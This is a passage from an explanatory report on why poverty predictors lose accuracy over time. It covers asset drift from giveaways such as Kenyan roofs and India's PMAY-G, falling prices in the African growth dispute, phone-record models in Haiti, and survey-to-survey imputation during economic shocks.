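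Timing may also have contributed. Interviewers visited the households between May 2016 and June 2017, roughly two years or more before the satellites took the images. Recipients who kept replacing roofs after the survey would look wealthier in the images than in the survey, though later construction would also have raised the footprint estimate.

The explanation determines which features of a poverty formula to distrust after a cash programme. If the eligibility rule was responsible, the damage should be confined to the features the programme used to select people. If the lump sum was responsible, motorcycles, refrigerators and any other item that poor families want but cannot save up for are also suspect.

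### Leaving out what the programme touched

Huang and colleagues recommend that evaluators ignore any feature that a programme has directly affected. They note, for example, that after a programme hands out food, what people eat no longer indicates how well off they are. Similarly, someone evaluating a road-building programme from satellite images should exclude the new roads and look at other signs of prosperity. In Kenya, this means using building footprint and discarding roof material.

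The advice is hard to follow with the usual satellite models, which estimate wealth directly from images. Such a model uses whatever in the image helps it predict wealth, and its developers may be unable to tell whether it uses roofs or to stop it from doing so. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by using a network only to measure buildings and a separate equation with one visible slope to convert the measurement into wealth.

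Leaving out a feature is easier in a proxy means test, which already lists its features one by one, but just deleting the term is the wrong way to do it. In the invented formula from the beginning, a metal roof adds 0.30 to the logarithm of predicted consumption, and the programme accepts households predicted to consume less than $2.50 a day. A family of five with a thatched roof and no refrigerator has a predicted consumption of $2.01. If a charity gives it a metal roof, the prediction rises to $2.72 and the family loses its benefit, although its actual consumption hasn't changed. If the ministry then deletes the roof term, the family's prediction returns to $2.01, but the prediction for a family of four that paid for its own metal roof falls from $3.06 to $2.27, and the programme accepts that family by mistake.

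The statistician should instead go back to the original survey, remove the roof column and fit the formula again, which changes the remaining weights. Refrigerators, for instance, would probably get a larger weight, because many of the families that own one also have a metal roof. Refitting requires no new consumption data. If the giveaway changed only people's roofs, the relation between consumption and all the other features has not changed since the survey, and the refitted formula is as good as it would have been if the survey had never asked about roofs.

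The formula refitted without roofs is also less accurate than the original was when new, because roofs helped predict poverty. In Kenya the discarded measure was the more precise of the two. How much accuracy a ministry should be willing to lose depends on the size of the giveaway. If one household in a hundred received a roof, refitting would make the predictions worse for the other 99 to correct one. It would then be better to keep the question and record the recipient's old roof instead of the new one, which requires a list of who received what. Dropping a feature may also leave little to predict with if the formula has only a few. In the thousand-household example, refrigerator ownership is the only feature, so dropping it leaves only random selection.

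### A house that comes with a toilet, gas and electricity

The remedy depends on the programme having left some good features unchanged, and India's rural housing scheme leaves fewer than most. Under the Pradhan Mantri Awaas Yojana-Gramin (PMAY-G), the government gives poor rural families 120,000 rupees in the plains, or 130,000 in hill states, to build a house with solid walls and a solid roof. According to the Ministry of Rural Development's *Pradhan Mantri Awas Yojana- Rural* (2024), families had completed 26.7 million of these houses by November 2024, and the government has approved money for 20 million beyond its original target of 29.5 million.

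*Amenities to Houseless People in Rural Areas* (2024), a Ministry of Rural Development reply to a question in parliament, lists the other support that comes with a PMAY-G house: 12,000 rupees for a toilet, about 27,000 rupees in wages for work on the building, and connections for water, cooking gas and electricity through related schemes. A family that had a mud hut and an open fire can acquire a solid roof, a toilet, gas, piped water and electric light within a short time. Wealth indexes rely on features like these. A statistician who dropped the roof from a formula because of PMAY-G would still be counting four other items that some of the same families received with it.

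Part of the resulting rise in a family's score is accurate, because the family lives better and a measure of consumption that includes the value of housing should go up. But the score overstates the gain if it also implies that the family can now spend more on food, clothes and medicine, as families with such houses generally could when most of them had paid for the houses themselves. The ministry's figures count houses and contain no data on consumption, so they can't be used to estimate the overstatement. The Kenyan result suggests the overstatement is plausibly large, since roofs were misleading there even though families were free to choose what to buy.

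Recalculating a wealth index on newer data would not necessarily help, because principal component analysis gives more weight to items that tend to be found in the same homes. Suppose that out of 1,000 households, 100 have both a solid roof and gas, 100 have only the roof, 100 have only gas and 700 have neither. The correlation between the two items is 0.375. If a scheme then gives both items to 300 of the 700 households that had neither, the correlation rises to 0.60. If these recipients mostly lack the other possessions in the index, the recalculated index will put more weight on roofs and gas than the old one did, and a good part of what it measures as wealth will be enrolment in the scheme.

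The ministry has the records needed for a correction. It records the location of each house in photographs taken during construction, and it pays the grant into accounts linked to the recipient's national identity number. If the agencies that run surveys and registries could use those records, they could flag houses built under the scheme or score each family on its previous home. This would correct for the new roof, but it would do less for gas and electricity, which many families obtained through other schemes without getting a house.

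### India's list of disqualifying possessions

PMAY-G also decides who gets a house using a checklist that includes possessions. A family qualifies if it is homeless or lives in no more than two rooms with makeshift walls and a makeshift roof, and if no exclusion rule applies. The 2016 rules excluded any family that had a refrigerator, a landline telephone, a motorised two-wheeler or a mechanised fishing boat, or a member with an income above 10,000 rupees a month.

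Such a list is more brittle than a regression formula. Under the invented formula, a large enough family with a refrigerator could still score below the cut-off. The checklist excludes any family that gets an old refrigerator from a relative or is given one by a state government, however poor it is in other respects.

The rules came from a 2011 national census of living conditions. The Ministry of Rural Development's *Allocation of Houses under PMAY-G* (2025) explains that officials applied them to the census records to draw up the first waiting list. Between January 2018 and March 2019, the states registered 39 million households that claimed the census had missed them, and 27.9 million of these passed checks by village assemblies. Officials used the 2011 rules for this second list too. The two lists account for about 38 million of the 49.5 million houses the government has committed to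 support.

In August 2024 the cabinet approved another five years of the scheme and a new survey of eligible families using "modified exclusion criteria". A month later, Business Today's *PMAY-G 'automatic exclusion' norms relaxed* (2024) reported the minister's announcement that families with a refrigerator, a landline, a two-wheeler or a motorised fishing boat could now apply, and that the income limit had risen to 15,000 rupees. Three- and four-wheeled vehicles still disqualify a family, and so do a government job, income tax payments and a farm credit card with a limit of 50,000 rupees or more.

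Official documents conflict on part of this. The ministry's note of November 2024 confirms the change for two-wheelers and fishing boats but still lists refrigerators and landlines among the assets that disqualify a family. A written reply to parliament two weeks later removed all four from the list, according to the journalist Basant Kumar Mohanty (2024) in *Pradhan Mantri Awas Yojana-Grameen revised criteria leave beneficiaries concerned*. The reply matches the minister's announcement, so the note probably repeats an old list.

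The government has not said that it made the change because refrigerators no longer distinguish richer villagers from poorer ones. PMINDIA's *Cabinet approves implementation of the Pradhan Mantri Awaas Yojana*, the announcement on the prime minister's website, gives no reason for the new criteria, and neither does the Ministry of Rural Development's *Waiting List of Beneficiaries under PMAY-G* (2025). The ministry's note of November 2024 gives the reason as "to enhance inclusivity", which would fit any relaxation of the rules, whether or not the relation between refrigerators and poverty had changed.

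A proxy can go out of date even when it is an amount of money, as the income limit did. Ten thousand rupees bought less in 2024 than in 2016, so the fixed limit excluded progressively poorer families. Anees Thillenkery of Ekta Parishad, an organisation that campaigns for the landless, told Mohanty that the 2016 limit was equivalent to 20,000 rupees in 2024 and that the new limit of 15,000 was therefore unjustified. His figure implies that prices rose by about 9 percent a year. The new limit keeps up with inflation of about 5 percent a year, which is much closer to what India experienced. Activists also fear that officials will exclude casual labourers wherever the state's notified wage exceeds 500 rupees a day. At 500 rupees a day, a labourer earns 15,000 a month only by working thirty days, so this depends on whether officials count the days people actually work.

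### What a connection can still indicate

The government's cooking-gas programme, the Pradhan Mantri Ujjwala Yojana, reached far more families than those in scheme houses. By September 2019 it had provided 80 million free gas connections to poor households, and separate campaigns built toilets and extended the electricity grid. These amenities became more common among the poor, but the totals do not show how far the gap in consumption between households with and without them has narrowed. Measuring that change would require surveys of both consumption and amenities from before and after the programmes. A statistician could then fit a formula that predicts consumption to each survey and compare the weights on each amenity.

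If 97 of every 100 households have electricity and 40 are poor, lack of electricity can identify at most 3 of the 40 poor households. A survey question about electricity is then almost useless for identifying the poor, whatever the reason electricity spread.

The effect of an almost universal amenity on an old formula depends on how the programme sets its threshold. Suppose every thatched home in the invented example gets a metal roof. The prediction for each of those families rises by 35 percent, and all those with predicted consumption between $1.85 and $2.50 lose their benefit at once. A programme that instead accepts the lowest-scoring 30 percent of households is affected much less, because the roof now adds the same amount to every score and no longer changes the ranking. Partial coverage is worse for a ranking, because poor families that received the roof then score higher than equally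 poor families that did not.

Rwanda's campaign aimed to eliminate all thatched roofs, while Mexico's programme replaced dirt floors with concrete in only some of the homes that had them. Interviewers commonly record both roof and floor materials. A campaign like Rwanda's could distort poverty estimates further if families had to pay for part of the new roof, because they would have less to spend on everything else just as their asset score rose.

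A survey may recover some of the lost information by asking about use instead of access. The free gas connection spares a family the initial cost, but the family still has to pay for refills, and a poor one may go back to firewood. The number of cylinders a household bought in the past year could therefore still track consumption after the connection itself no longer does. Similarly, the amount of electricity a home uses should be more informative than whether it has a meter. These are reasonable guesses that a consumption survey could test, but heavy enough subsidies for refills or electricity would make the corresponding measure fail too.

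## Falling prices and the spread of technology

Televisions and phones also reach poor homes without government or charity funding, because manufacturers learn to make them more cheaply. In the thousand-household example, a fall in prices made the old predictor estimate that 250 households were poor when 400 were. Economists have debated whether the same kind of error made living standards across Africa appear to grow three or four times as fast as they did.

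### The dispute over African growth

According to international statistics, household consumption in sub-Saharan Africa grew by about 1 percent a year from around 1990. *The African Growth Miracle* (Young 2012) estimates 3.4 to 3.7 percent. Over twenty years, consumption would grow by between a fifth and a quarter at the lower rate and roughly double at Young's.

Young used the Demographic and Health Surveys of 29 countries instead of the national accounts, which are poor in much of Africa. The surveys record people's possessions, the quality of their housing, whether their children survive and go to school, and how women divide their time, but not consumption. To estimate consumption, Young had to know how much of it goes with a given set of possessions and schooling. The economist Shanta Devarajan, in the World Bank's *Has the African Growth Miracle Already Happened?*, pointed out that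 Young assumed this relationship was constant. The result therefore depends on possessions and schooling not having decoupled from consumption over two decades.

In *An African Growth Miracle?*, Harttgen, Klasen and Vollmer (2012) compared growth in assets with growth in income and consumption, using both national figures and household data, and found an extremely weak relationship. They also found a good deal of what they called asset drift, meaning that ownership had grown without matching growth in income or consumption. They found no evidence of a miracle beyond the growth that GDP and consumption figures already showed.

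### Why ownership can outgrow consumption

Falling prices are the simplest cause of asset drift. In an invented example, the share of households with a phone rises by 0.4 percentage points for every 1 percent increase in consumption, and by 0.1 points for every 1 percent fall in the price of phones. If consumption grows by 1 percent a year and phones get 10 percent cheaper each year, ownership rises by 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 points a year. An analyst who knows only the link with consumption would divide 1.4 by 0.4 and conclude that consumption is growing by 3.5 percent a year. The example shows that an ordinary fall in prices could produce a gap as large as the one in dispute.

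An analyst cannot foresee this from a single survey, because everyone in it faces roughly the same prices. The survey shows how ownership differs between rich and poor, but not how it changes when phones get cheaper for both.

Subtracting the price effect would require knowing how far prices have fallen, which is hard to measure for phones. *The mysterious cross-country dispersion in mobile phone price trends* (2019) compares official phone price indices in 12 countries between 2008 and 2018. Some of the indices were flat, and others fell by as much as 25 percent a year. Because phones improve so quickly, the measured price change depends heavily on how each statistical office adjusts for quality, though the study does not fully explain the differences between countries.

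Tastes also change. Harttgen and colleagues argued that people may want an item more once their neighbours have it and it has become part of a normal home. A family might then buy a phone and spend less on something else, which would raise its asset score but not its total consumption.

Possessions are a stock and consumption is a flow, so when goods last for years, ownership can rise while spending stays the same. Suppose that in a village of 1,000 households, none of which has a refrigerator at first, 50 households without one buy one every year, and each refrigerator lasts ten years. After a decade, 500 households own one, although the village has spent the same amount on refrigerators every year. If families then keep them for fifteen years, ownership climbs to 750, again with no extra spending. An old refrigerator still keeps food cold, but as Devarajan explained, when the average age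 of people's possessions is rising, the benefit they get from them grows more slowly than the number they own.

The last mechanism, public provision, affects measures that falling prices do not. Young treated young people's education as a sign of household consumption, but children also go to school because the state has built one nearby. Like free roofs and gas connections, a new public school changes what the proxy indicates about a family's own spending.

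### What can be said for Young

Random errors weaken any correlation, so the weak relationship that Harttgen and colleagues found is less decisive than it sounds. If errors make up three quarters of the variation in measured consumption growth and half of the variation in measured asset growth, the measured correlation will be only √(0.25 × 0.5), or 0.35, even if the true quantities are perfectly correlated. Young turned to assets because the other figures were bad. A weak correlation shows that at least one of the two series is a poor guide to the other, but not which one is wrong.

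Ghana provides some evidence that official GDP figures were too low. Jerven (2014), in *African growth miracle or statistical tragedy?*, describes how the country's statisticians replaced a method of calculating GDP that dated from the 1990s, which raised their estimate for 2010 from 25.6 billion to 44.8 billion cedi. The old accounts had included no data on mobile phones and had missed the growth of private schools. A survey that asked about phones and school attendance would have picked up some of both. Jerven therefore thinks the objection about phone prices makes sense in theory but overlooks that, in practice, the spread of phones was part of the growth that GDP had missed.

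Jerven's figures for the revision suggest that Ghana had been both richer and growing faster than its accounts showed. Only the faster growth would support Young's argument. The new estimate was 60 percent above the old one for 2006 and 75 percent above it for 2010, so the old method understated growth between those years by about 2.7 percentage points a year, before adjusting for inflation. That is close to the gap between Young's estimate and the official statistics, but it comes from one country over four years, most of them probably later than the surveys Young used.

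Jerven, however, argues that in most African countries GDP is higher, and recent growth slower, than the official figures show. When statisticians add previously uncounted activity only from a certain year onwards, as they did in Ghana, the economy seems to grow suddenly in that year. He also notes that Young's sample leaves out the less peaceful countries, where surveyors could not work.

Other research supports the view that living standards improved, without establishing how fast consumption grew. Burger, Booysen and colleagues (2006) found that the average asset score in Ghana rose strongly between 1993 and 2003, when the economy was also growing. They had checked the score against the market value of households' wealth, but only for 1998, and a check in a single year can't detect drift. In Tanzania, researchers revisited households after some twenty years and found them markedly richer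 in assets, although consumption-based measures of poverty suggested that growth had largely bypassed rural people. *Economic growth, rural assets and prosperity* cautions that the improvement need not have come from GDP growth. In *Africa's Growth Miracles*, Lagakos, Otoo and Tabuenca argue that the continent's growth since 2000 is unlikely to be a measurement error, since poverty fell considerably in many countries. This supports the growth in the official figures, but not Young's claim that actual growth was several times higher.

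Klasen suggested to Devarajan that both sides might be right about different things. Private consumption leaves out the schools, clinics and water that governments provide, while Young's measures include some of their benefits. Devarajan was not wholly convinced, because the services poor people receive are often so bad that counting them may overstate the gain. After reviewing how researchers have used asset indices in Africa, Johnston and Abreu (2016) similarly conclude in *The asset debates* that most of the indices show real improvements in household possessions, health and education, but do not justify simple conclusions about the growth of income or of a middle class.

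That seems the best interpretation of the evidence. Young's figure may reflect living conditions in a broad sense, but treating it as an estimate of consumption requires an assumption that cheaper phones alone would violate. Doubts about Young's figure don't make the official rate of 1 percent reliable. The broad reading is also little help to a ministry that defines poverty by consumption, since a family can have a phone and a school nearby and still not have enough to eat.

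### Comparing one survey with another

An ordinary wealth index cannot show drift, because its average is zero in every survey. An index with fixed weights rises when ownership rises, but the rise could mean either that people have become richer or that goods have become cheaper.

Both problems appear in an index with refrigerators as its only item. At the time of the survey, 40 percent of households own one, so an owner scores (1 − 0.4)/0.49 = 1.22 and a non-owner scores −0.82. After the price falls, 70 percent own one. If the analyst recalculates the index, an owner scores 0.65, a non-owner scores −1.53 and the mean is still zero. If the analyst keeps the original mean and standard deviation, the mean score rises by 0.61 standard deviations, although nobody's income has changed.

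In the version where the economy grew, 70 percent of households also ended up with refrigerators, and every score would be the same. Poverty really fell in that case, which the fixed index shows but the recalculated one hides. No choice of weights can distinguish the two cases, because the data on possessions are identical.

Researchers have nevertheless devised several ways to make wealth scores comparable over time, each replacing the missing information with an assumption. One is to pool all the surveys and calculate a single set of weights. Varghese, Adair and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in asset-based wealth across the life course in birth cohorts*, did this for groups of people followed for 18 to 50 years in Brazil, Guatemala, India, the Philippines and South Africa. The average wealth score rose in all five countries. In Guatemala, it rose from −1.31 to 0.91.

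Varghese and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes material goods keep the same meaning over time. To check this, they compared the pooled scores with scores calculated separately for each round of interviews, and found rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.99. This is good evidence that the pooled index ranks households much as the separate scores do, but it can't rule out drift, which may raise every household's score without changing the order.

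Pooling data across years can build some of the trend into the weights. Items can occur together, and so get large weights, only because they were common in the same decade. In the Indian group, mobile phones had a weight of 0.81 and landlines 0.01. Radios had a negative weight in Brazil, Guatemala and India, probably in part because people owned them in the earlier and poorer years. If an index gives goods larger weights because they are modern, its average will rise over time.

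The International Wealth Index applies the same idea to the whole developing world. Its weights come from 2.1 million households in 165 surveys, conducted in 97 countries between 1996 and 2011 (Mayfour and Hruschka, 2022, *Assessing comparative asset-based measures of material wealth as predictors of physical growth*). The index runs from 0 to 100 and has only twelve items, including a television, a phone, a car and the quality of the floor. Because the weights do not change when new surveys appear, a phone adds the same number of points in any country and any year, whether its owner bought it as a luxury in 1996 or for a few dollars in 2011.

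Two of the twelve items ask about lists of goods that can differ between surveys. One asks whether a household owns anything from a list of cheap goods, worth less than $50, and the other does the same for expensive goods, worth more than $250. If analysts moved a good from the expensive list to the cheap one when its price fell, these two items would drift less than the other ten, which can't be adjusted this way.

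The Comparative Wealth Index, which Rutstein and Staveteig devised for the Demographic and Health Surveys, keeps each survey's own weights and converts its scores to the scale of a reference survey, Vietnam in 2005. The conversion uses eight anchor points. Four are the average scores of households with one, two, three or four unmet basic needs, such as adequate sanitation or enough space. The other four are the scores at which half of households own a television, a refrigerator, a car or truck, and a landline. A straight line fitted through the eight pairs of scores is then used to convert all the other scores.

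If televisions become cheaper, the point at which half of households own one moves down to poorer families. The method then equates these families with Vietnamese households that paid the old price, so the whole country looks richer than it is. The other seven anchors limit this error. If the slope of the line stays about the same, a household's converted score rises by roughly an eighth of the distance the television anchor has moved. The method therefore works better than fixed weights if only one good has become cheaper, but not if all of them have. Landlines can make a country look poorer than it is, because where families have bought mobile phones instead, only the very rich reach half-ownership of landlines, if any group does.

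A fourth approach, the Absolute Wealth Estimate, uses possessions only to rank households. It then assigns each household a dollar amount based on the country's GDP per person and inequality. The average comes from national statistics, so asset drift cannot inflate it, but Young had set out to replace statistics of this kind.

Mayfour and Hruschka tested all these comparable indices, except the pooled birth-cohort index, on more than 300 surveys in 84 countries. The scores were closely correlated, at 0.7 to 0.9, and the International Wealth Index was usually the best at accounting for differences in women's body mass, children's height and infant mortality. This supports using it in health research but is not evidence against drift, because vaccines and clean water can improve children's health in the same years that phones become cheaper, even if families consume no more.

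### When nearly everyone has a phone

Like an electricity connection, a phone stops distinguishing most households once it is common enough. In *Is the lack of smartphone data skewing wealth indices in low-income settings?*, Poirier, Bärnighausen and colleagues (2021) measured how much worse a wealth index performs if interviewers keep asking only whether a household has a phone. In 2018 they surveyed 3,028 households in and around Nouna, a town in the rural northwest of Burkina Faso, and recorded both their expenditure and their possessions.

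About 84 percent of the households had a phone, including 17.5 percent that had a smartphone. Average spending was 16,748 CFA francs a month (about €26) in households without a phone, 44,691 in those with only an ordinary phone and 58,726 in those with a smartphone. A yes-or-no question about phone ownership does not distinguish between the last two groups.

Poirier and colleagues calculated one wealth index with just that question, and another that added the number of phones, the number of smartphones and whether the household bought mobile data. With standard principal component analysis, the additional questions raised the rank correlation between the index and expenditure from 0.38 to 0.47. Most of the improvement was at the top of the wealth distribution. Households in the richest fifth spent about 3.5 times as much as those in the poorest fifth under the first index, and about 4.7 times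 as much under the second. The estimated link between wealth and diabetes, which is more common among richer people in Nouna, also became stronger.

The loss is smaller than these figures suggest when the aim is to choose who gets a benefit, because selecting the poorest fifth does not require finding out which better-off households have smartphones. The old question still helped to identify the poorest households, since those without any phone spent little more than a third as much as those with an ordinary one.

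The extra questions also made no difference when Poirier and colleagues used polychoric principal component analysis, with the correlation with expenditure at 0.49 with or without the smartphone data. This method assumes that each answer reflects a position on a hidden continuous scale, so it can use ordered grades, such as a poor, middling or good toilet, that the standard method reduces to yes or no. The other items evidently contained most of the same information, some of which the standard method had lost. A survey organisation that cannot add questions could therefore recover much of the loss by switching to the polychoric method.

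Adding a smartphone question would help only for a while. Poirier and colleagues expect that where smartphones have become common, lacking one will be a sign of low status, and the question will then help to identify the poor instead of the rich. Their sample was limited to people aged 40 or over, who probably had fewer smartphones than the general population. A formula fitted in Nouna in 2018 would reflect how smartphone ownership was related to wealth among those people in that year.

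### Phone records in Haiti

Predictors based on phone records face a different problem, because people find other ways to communicate. Barriga-Cabanillas, Korb and Lybbert (2024), in *Time Is (Not) Money*, tested how accurate such a predictor remained over time in Haiti. Interviewers surveyed 4,267 households in person in 2018, and in April 2021 they tried to phone the people who had given a number. The researchers could match 505 of them to the largest phone company's records for both periods. For each person, they calculated 998 features from four months of records shortly after the first survey, and again from four months just before the second. They excluded some features, such as the exact locations of phone towers, and trained models on the rest to predict a wealth index based on 14 possessions.

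R-squared is the share of the variation in the index that the predictions explain. The three results for these 505 people were:

| Model trained on | Tested on | Correlation | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2018 | 0.438 | 0.192 |
| 2018 | 2021 | 0.366 | 0.130 |
| 2021 | 2021 | 0.318 | 0.101 |

The old model became less accurate, as expected, but the model trained on the new survey and new phone records was even less accurate.

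According to the study's abstract, the old model's predictive capacity is 15 to 30 percent below that of a model trained on the second wave, but the published results show the old model ahead. The percentages roughly match the old model's decline between 2018 and 2021, when the correlation fell by 16 percent and R-squared by 32 percent. The introduction describes the finding as a decline over time, so the abstract is probably badly worded.

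The old model's lead over the new one is probably not real either. Barriga-Cabanillas and colleagues trained the 2018 model on the same 505 people whose wealth it later predicted. Many of them had similar possessions and phone habits in both years, so training on them could have raised the model's score. They tested the 2021 model only on people left out of its training. The old model might have scored well below 0.130 if it had been tested on new people too.

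The first and last rows of the table give the fairest comparison, since each of those models was tested on people outside its training data, with a survey and phone records from the same period. R-squared fell by almost half, from 0.192 to 0.101. This suggests that the features contained less information about wealth than before, because a model trained on the new data should have done about as well as the first if the relation between phone use and wealth had merely changed. Retraining cannot recover information that the phone company no longer records, although it can correct the weight on a feature.

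Messaging apps could have had this effect. When two people speak over WhatsApp, the phone company records that data passed through its network, but not who called whom or how often. Customers' call records may therefore become sparser even if they talk to others as much as before. Barriga-Cabanillas and colleagues propose this explanation but leave testing it to later work. One hint that it may be right is that none of the ten most important features in their 2018 model concerned mobile data, while the number of data transactions ranked first in 2021. The models were small, so these rankings may be partly due to chance.

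The four-country study of phone records by Aiken and colleagues also supports the idea. They trained separate models on each type of record to predict an asset index. Models that used only calls had correlations of 0.11 to 0.52, nearly as good as models that used every type of record. Models that used only mobile data had correlations of −0.01 to 0.14. If people switch from calls to data for their conversations, their activity shifts from the most informative type of record to one of the least informative.

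Chance is a serious alternative explanation. With 505 people, each correlation in the table has a margin of error of about 0.07 or 0.08, so the old model's decline from 0.438 to 0.366 could easily be sampling error. The gap between 0.438 and 0.318 is less likely to be, but the margin of error doesn't include the variation that comes from training a model on so few people. Aiken and colleagues found that accuracy improves rapidly until the training sample reaches one or two thousand. The loss of poorer and less educated people between the surveys makes the 505 unrepresentative of Haiti, but it can't explain the gap, because all three results are for the same people.

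The pandemic, which began between the two surveys, changed where people went and whom they called, and some families may have sold possessions to get by. Only 41 percent of those in the poorest fifth in 2018 were still in it in 2021. If the disruption temporarily weakened the link between phone use and wealth, the accuracy of a newly trained model could recover once life returned to normal, but it would not if apps caused the drop in accuracy.

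The wealth index may also have become a worse target. Interviewers visited people's homes to ask about possessions in 2018, but asked by phone in 2021. The share of people who reported electrical appliances rose from 25 to 54 percent, while reported ownership of televisions and of radios fell. Families may have bought that many appliances, or they may have understood the question differently over the phone. Errors in the 2021 answers would have lowered any model's score, however informative the phone records were. Since the target was an asset index, the study can't show how well the predictions tracked consumption in either year.

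A phone company could test the app explanation by comparing customers who hardly use mobile data with those who use it heavily. If apps caused the loss of accuracy, a model trained and tested on the light users should be about as accurate as in 2018. The pandemic and the change of interview method would have affected both groups, though not necessarily to the same extent.

Phone records are still useful in some countries. Aiken and colleagues obtained a correlation of 0.44 with the asset index in Côte d'Ivoire in 2023 and 0.42 in Malawi in 2024, when messaging apps were already widespread. The correlations might have been higher five years earlier, but the study, published in 2026, had only one wave of survey data for each of its four countries, so the researchers could not measure whether phone records were becoming less informative in any of them.

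## When incomes change and possessions do not

A household can lose half its income in a week and still have its roof and its refrigerator. If a lockdown closes the markets, or a government ends a fuel subsidy and prices jump, consumption falls at once, but a predictor based on possessions gives the same estimate as before. In the thousand-household example, the predictor still counts 400 poor households after the income shock, when there are 550. The predictor overestimates poverty when a cash transfer lets a family eat better without buying anything that lasts.

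### Estimating poverty between consumption surveys

Such errors can distort national poverty figures because consumption surveys are rare. The World Bank's *Measuring Welfare When It Matters Most* reports that in September 2023 the latest household surveys in the bank's global poverty database were, on average, more than six years old. To fill the gap, statisticians use survey-to-survey imputation. They fit a formula to the last survey that measured consumption, then apply it to a newer, shorter survey that asks perhaps 10 to 20 of the same questions but does not measure consumption. The method resembles a proxy means test, but it is used to count the poor rather than to choose who gets a benefit.

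To estimate the poverty rate from these predictions, the statistician adds a random error to each one, because households with identical features consume different amounts. These errors are typically as large as the errors in the original survey. She repeats this several times and averages the resulting poverty rates. Without the added errors, the predictions would cluster near the middle, and too few would fall below a low poverty line.

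For this reason, a poverty rate is harder to estimate than average consumption, as Yoshida, Kawashima and Takamatsu (2026) point out in *Survey-to-Survey Poverty Monitoring under Economic Shocks*. Suppose that households with a certain type of roof and family size consume $4 a day on average, and a tenth of them fall below a poverty line of $2.50. If some of these families lose income in a lockdown and others gain business, the average may stay at $4 while the share below the line doubles. An imputation that assumed the old spread of consumption would still estimate the average correctly, but it would count a tenth of these households as poor when the true share is a fifth.

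An earlier World Bank paper, *How Survey-to-Survey Imputation Can Fail*, found that imputing consumption into a Sri Lankan labour force survey gave the wrong poverty trend between 2006 and 2009. The method assumes that both surveys ask their questions in the same way, and that changes in the answers to the shared questions account for much of the change in spending over time. The second assumption can fail even if the questions predict very well who is poor in any one year. Schooling, for example, may distinguish rich families from poor ones, but adults' schooling hardly changes during a recession.

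### Better data or a better algorithm

Yoshida and colleagues tested whether more flexible machine learning could solve this problem. They began with a simulation, whose equations are in the World Bank's *Reproducibility Package for "Survey-to-Survey Poverty Monitoring under Economic Shocks"*:

Y = 2 + 3X + 1.5U + error

U = 1 + 1.5Z + error

Y is a household's welfare, X stands for ordinary features such as housing, U is an influence on welfare that the survey does not record, and Z is an indicator that tracks U. In the simulated crisis, the average of Z moves by 2, so the average of Y moves by 2 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 4.5. That is slightly more than one standard deviation of Y, if X and the errors each have a standard deviation of one. X does not move at all. (As published, the equations make Y rise, so Y has to be read as hardship for poverty to increase. With the signs reversed, the error would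 be just as large.)

A formula fitted to X alone estimates that 46 percent of households are poor when the true figure is 84 percent. Including Z removes almost all of the error. A more flexible algorithm that uses only X cannot correct the error, because any fixed formula produces the same estimates when its inputs have not changed.

The World Bank's *Poverty monitoring in crisis* compares ordinary regression with three machine-learning methods (random forests, gradient boosting and deep learning) on pairs of real surveys. In Uganda, poverty rose from 18.5 to 21.9 percent after the lockdowns of 2019/20, but models that used standard features predicted a fall. In Afghanistan, poverty rose from 38.3 percent in 2011/12 to 54.5 percent in 2016/17, but the standard models estimated the 2016/17 rate at 34 to 43 percent. Some of these estimates implied a rise and others a fall, and even the highest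 was more than 11 points too low.

Yoshida and colleagues next added questions whose answers change quickly with a family's circumstances, such as whether it had eaten meat or sugar in the past week. They call these questions proxies, but "fast-changing indicators" is clearer because roofs are also proxies. With these indicators, ordinary regression estimated poverty at 21.2 percent in Uganda and 53.3 percent in Afghanistan. This captured 2.7 points of Uganda's 3.4-point rise in poverty and 15 points of Afghanistan's 16.2-point rise. The machine-learning methods did no better overall than regression.

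In Rwanda, where the economy grew between 2005/06 and 2010/11, all four methods worked well without the extra questions. The difference makes sense, because families that become richer buy things, while those that become poorer rarely sell a roof or a refrigerator. But one expansion does not show that standard features are reliable whenever an economy grows. In the period at issue in the dispute over African growth, possessions may have spread much faster than consumption grew, and a model trained before such a period would have overstated the fall in poverty.

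World Bank reviewers Iska and Tariq (2026) reran the code with the restricted survey data and reproduced every table in *Survey-to-Survey Poverty Monitoring under Economic Shocks*. The remaining doubt is how typical the three countries are. Yoshida and colleagues describe them as illustrative and are extending the work to more than 50 countries.

### Meat, sugar and food subsidies

Fast-changing indicators can also stop tracking consumption. Suppose that 80 of the 400 poor households in the thousand-household example ate meat in the week before the survey, as did 480 of the other 600. A predictor trained only on this question assigns meat eaters a 14 percent chance of being poor and everyone else a 73 percent chance. An income shock then makes 150 more households poor, and they cut back on meat until they eat it as rarely as other poor households.

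| | Ate meat | Did not | Poor households predicted | Poor households in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the survey | 560 | 440 | 400 | 400 |
| Income shock | 470 | 530 | 453 | 550 |
| Income shock and meat subsidy | 690 | 310 | 324 | 550 |

After the shock, the estimate rises, but only by about a third as much as it should. As with refrigerators, a higher poverty rate raises the share of people who are poor both among those who eat meat (to 23 percent) and among those who don't (to 83 percent), and the old predictor doesn't account for either change. The real indicators in Uganda and Afghanistan did much better, presumably because several questions together separate poor households from others more sharply than one question can.

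Now suppose the government responds to the shock by subsidising meat, so that 60 percent of poor households eat it each week instead of 20 percent, though all 550 remain below the poverty line. The predictor gives an estimate of 324 poor households, fewer than before the crisis. A predictor that used refrigerators but not the meat question would have given 400, which is still wrong but closer to 550. This is a serious weakness, because governments are most likely to subsidise food or give it away during a crisis.

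Yoshida and colleagues recognise the problem in principle. In one of their simulations, the effect of Z on U rises from 1.5 to 2 during the crisis. By the equations above, the average of Y then moves by 6, but the old formula accounts for only 4.5, so Z corrects just part of the error. Another simulation compares eggs and milk as indicators of the harm done by an unrecorded conflict. The conflict's link with eggs changes between the two periods, but its link with milk does not.

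They also warn against inferior goods, which people consume less of as they grow richer, and recommend checking that each indicator moves consistently with other consumption items and the wider economy. That check would probably detect a subsidy on sugar alone, because families would eat more sugar while eating less meat and fewer eggs. It would be less useful after a general distribution of food, which could raise all the food indicators together. They also suggest asking people to rate their own economic situation, a measure that does not depend on the price of any one food. But people may judge themselves against their neighbours, and so report little change when the whole village has become poorer.

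Fast-changing indicators, such as whether a family has recently eaten meat, suit national estimates better than decisions about individual families, because a family that hopes for a benefit can leave meat out of its answers.

### A prediction contest across the pandemic

The World Bank's *Best within years, wrong across years* describes the results of a public contest that tested a much larger range of models. The World Bank ran it with DrivenData, a data-science competition company. Participants trained models on three surveys that included consumption, then predicted poverty in three newer surveys from which the organisers had removed the consumption data. During the contest, participants could see their accuracy on data from 2015 to 2018. The final ranking depended on data from 2022, after the pandemic, and they did not see those scores until the end.

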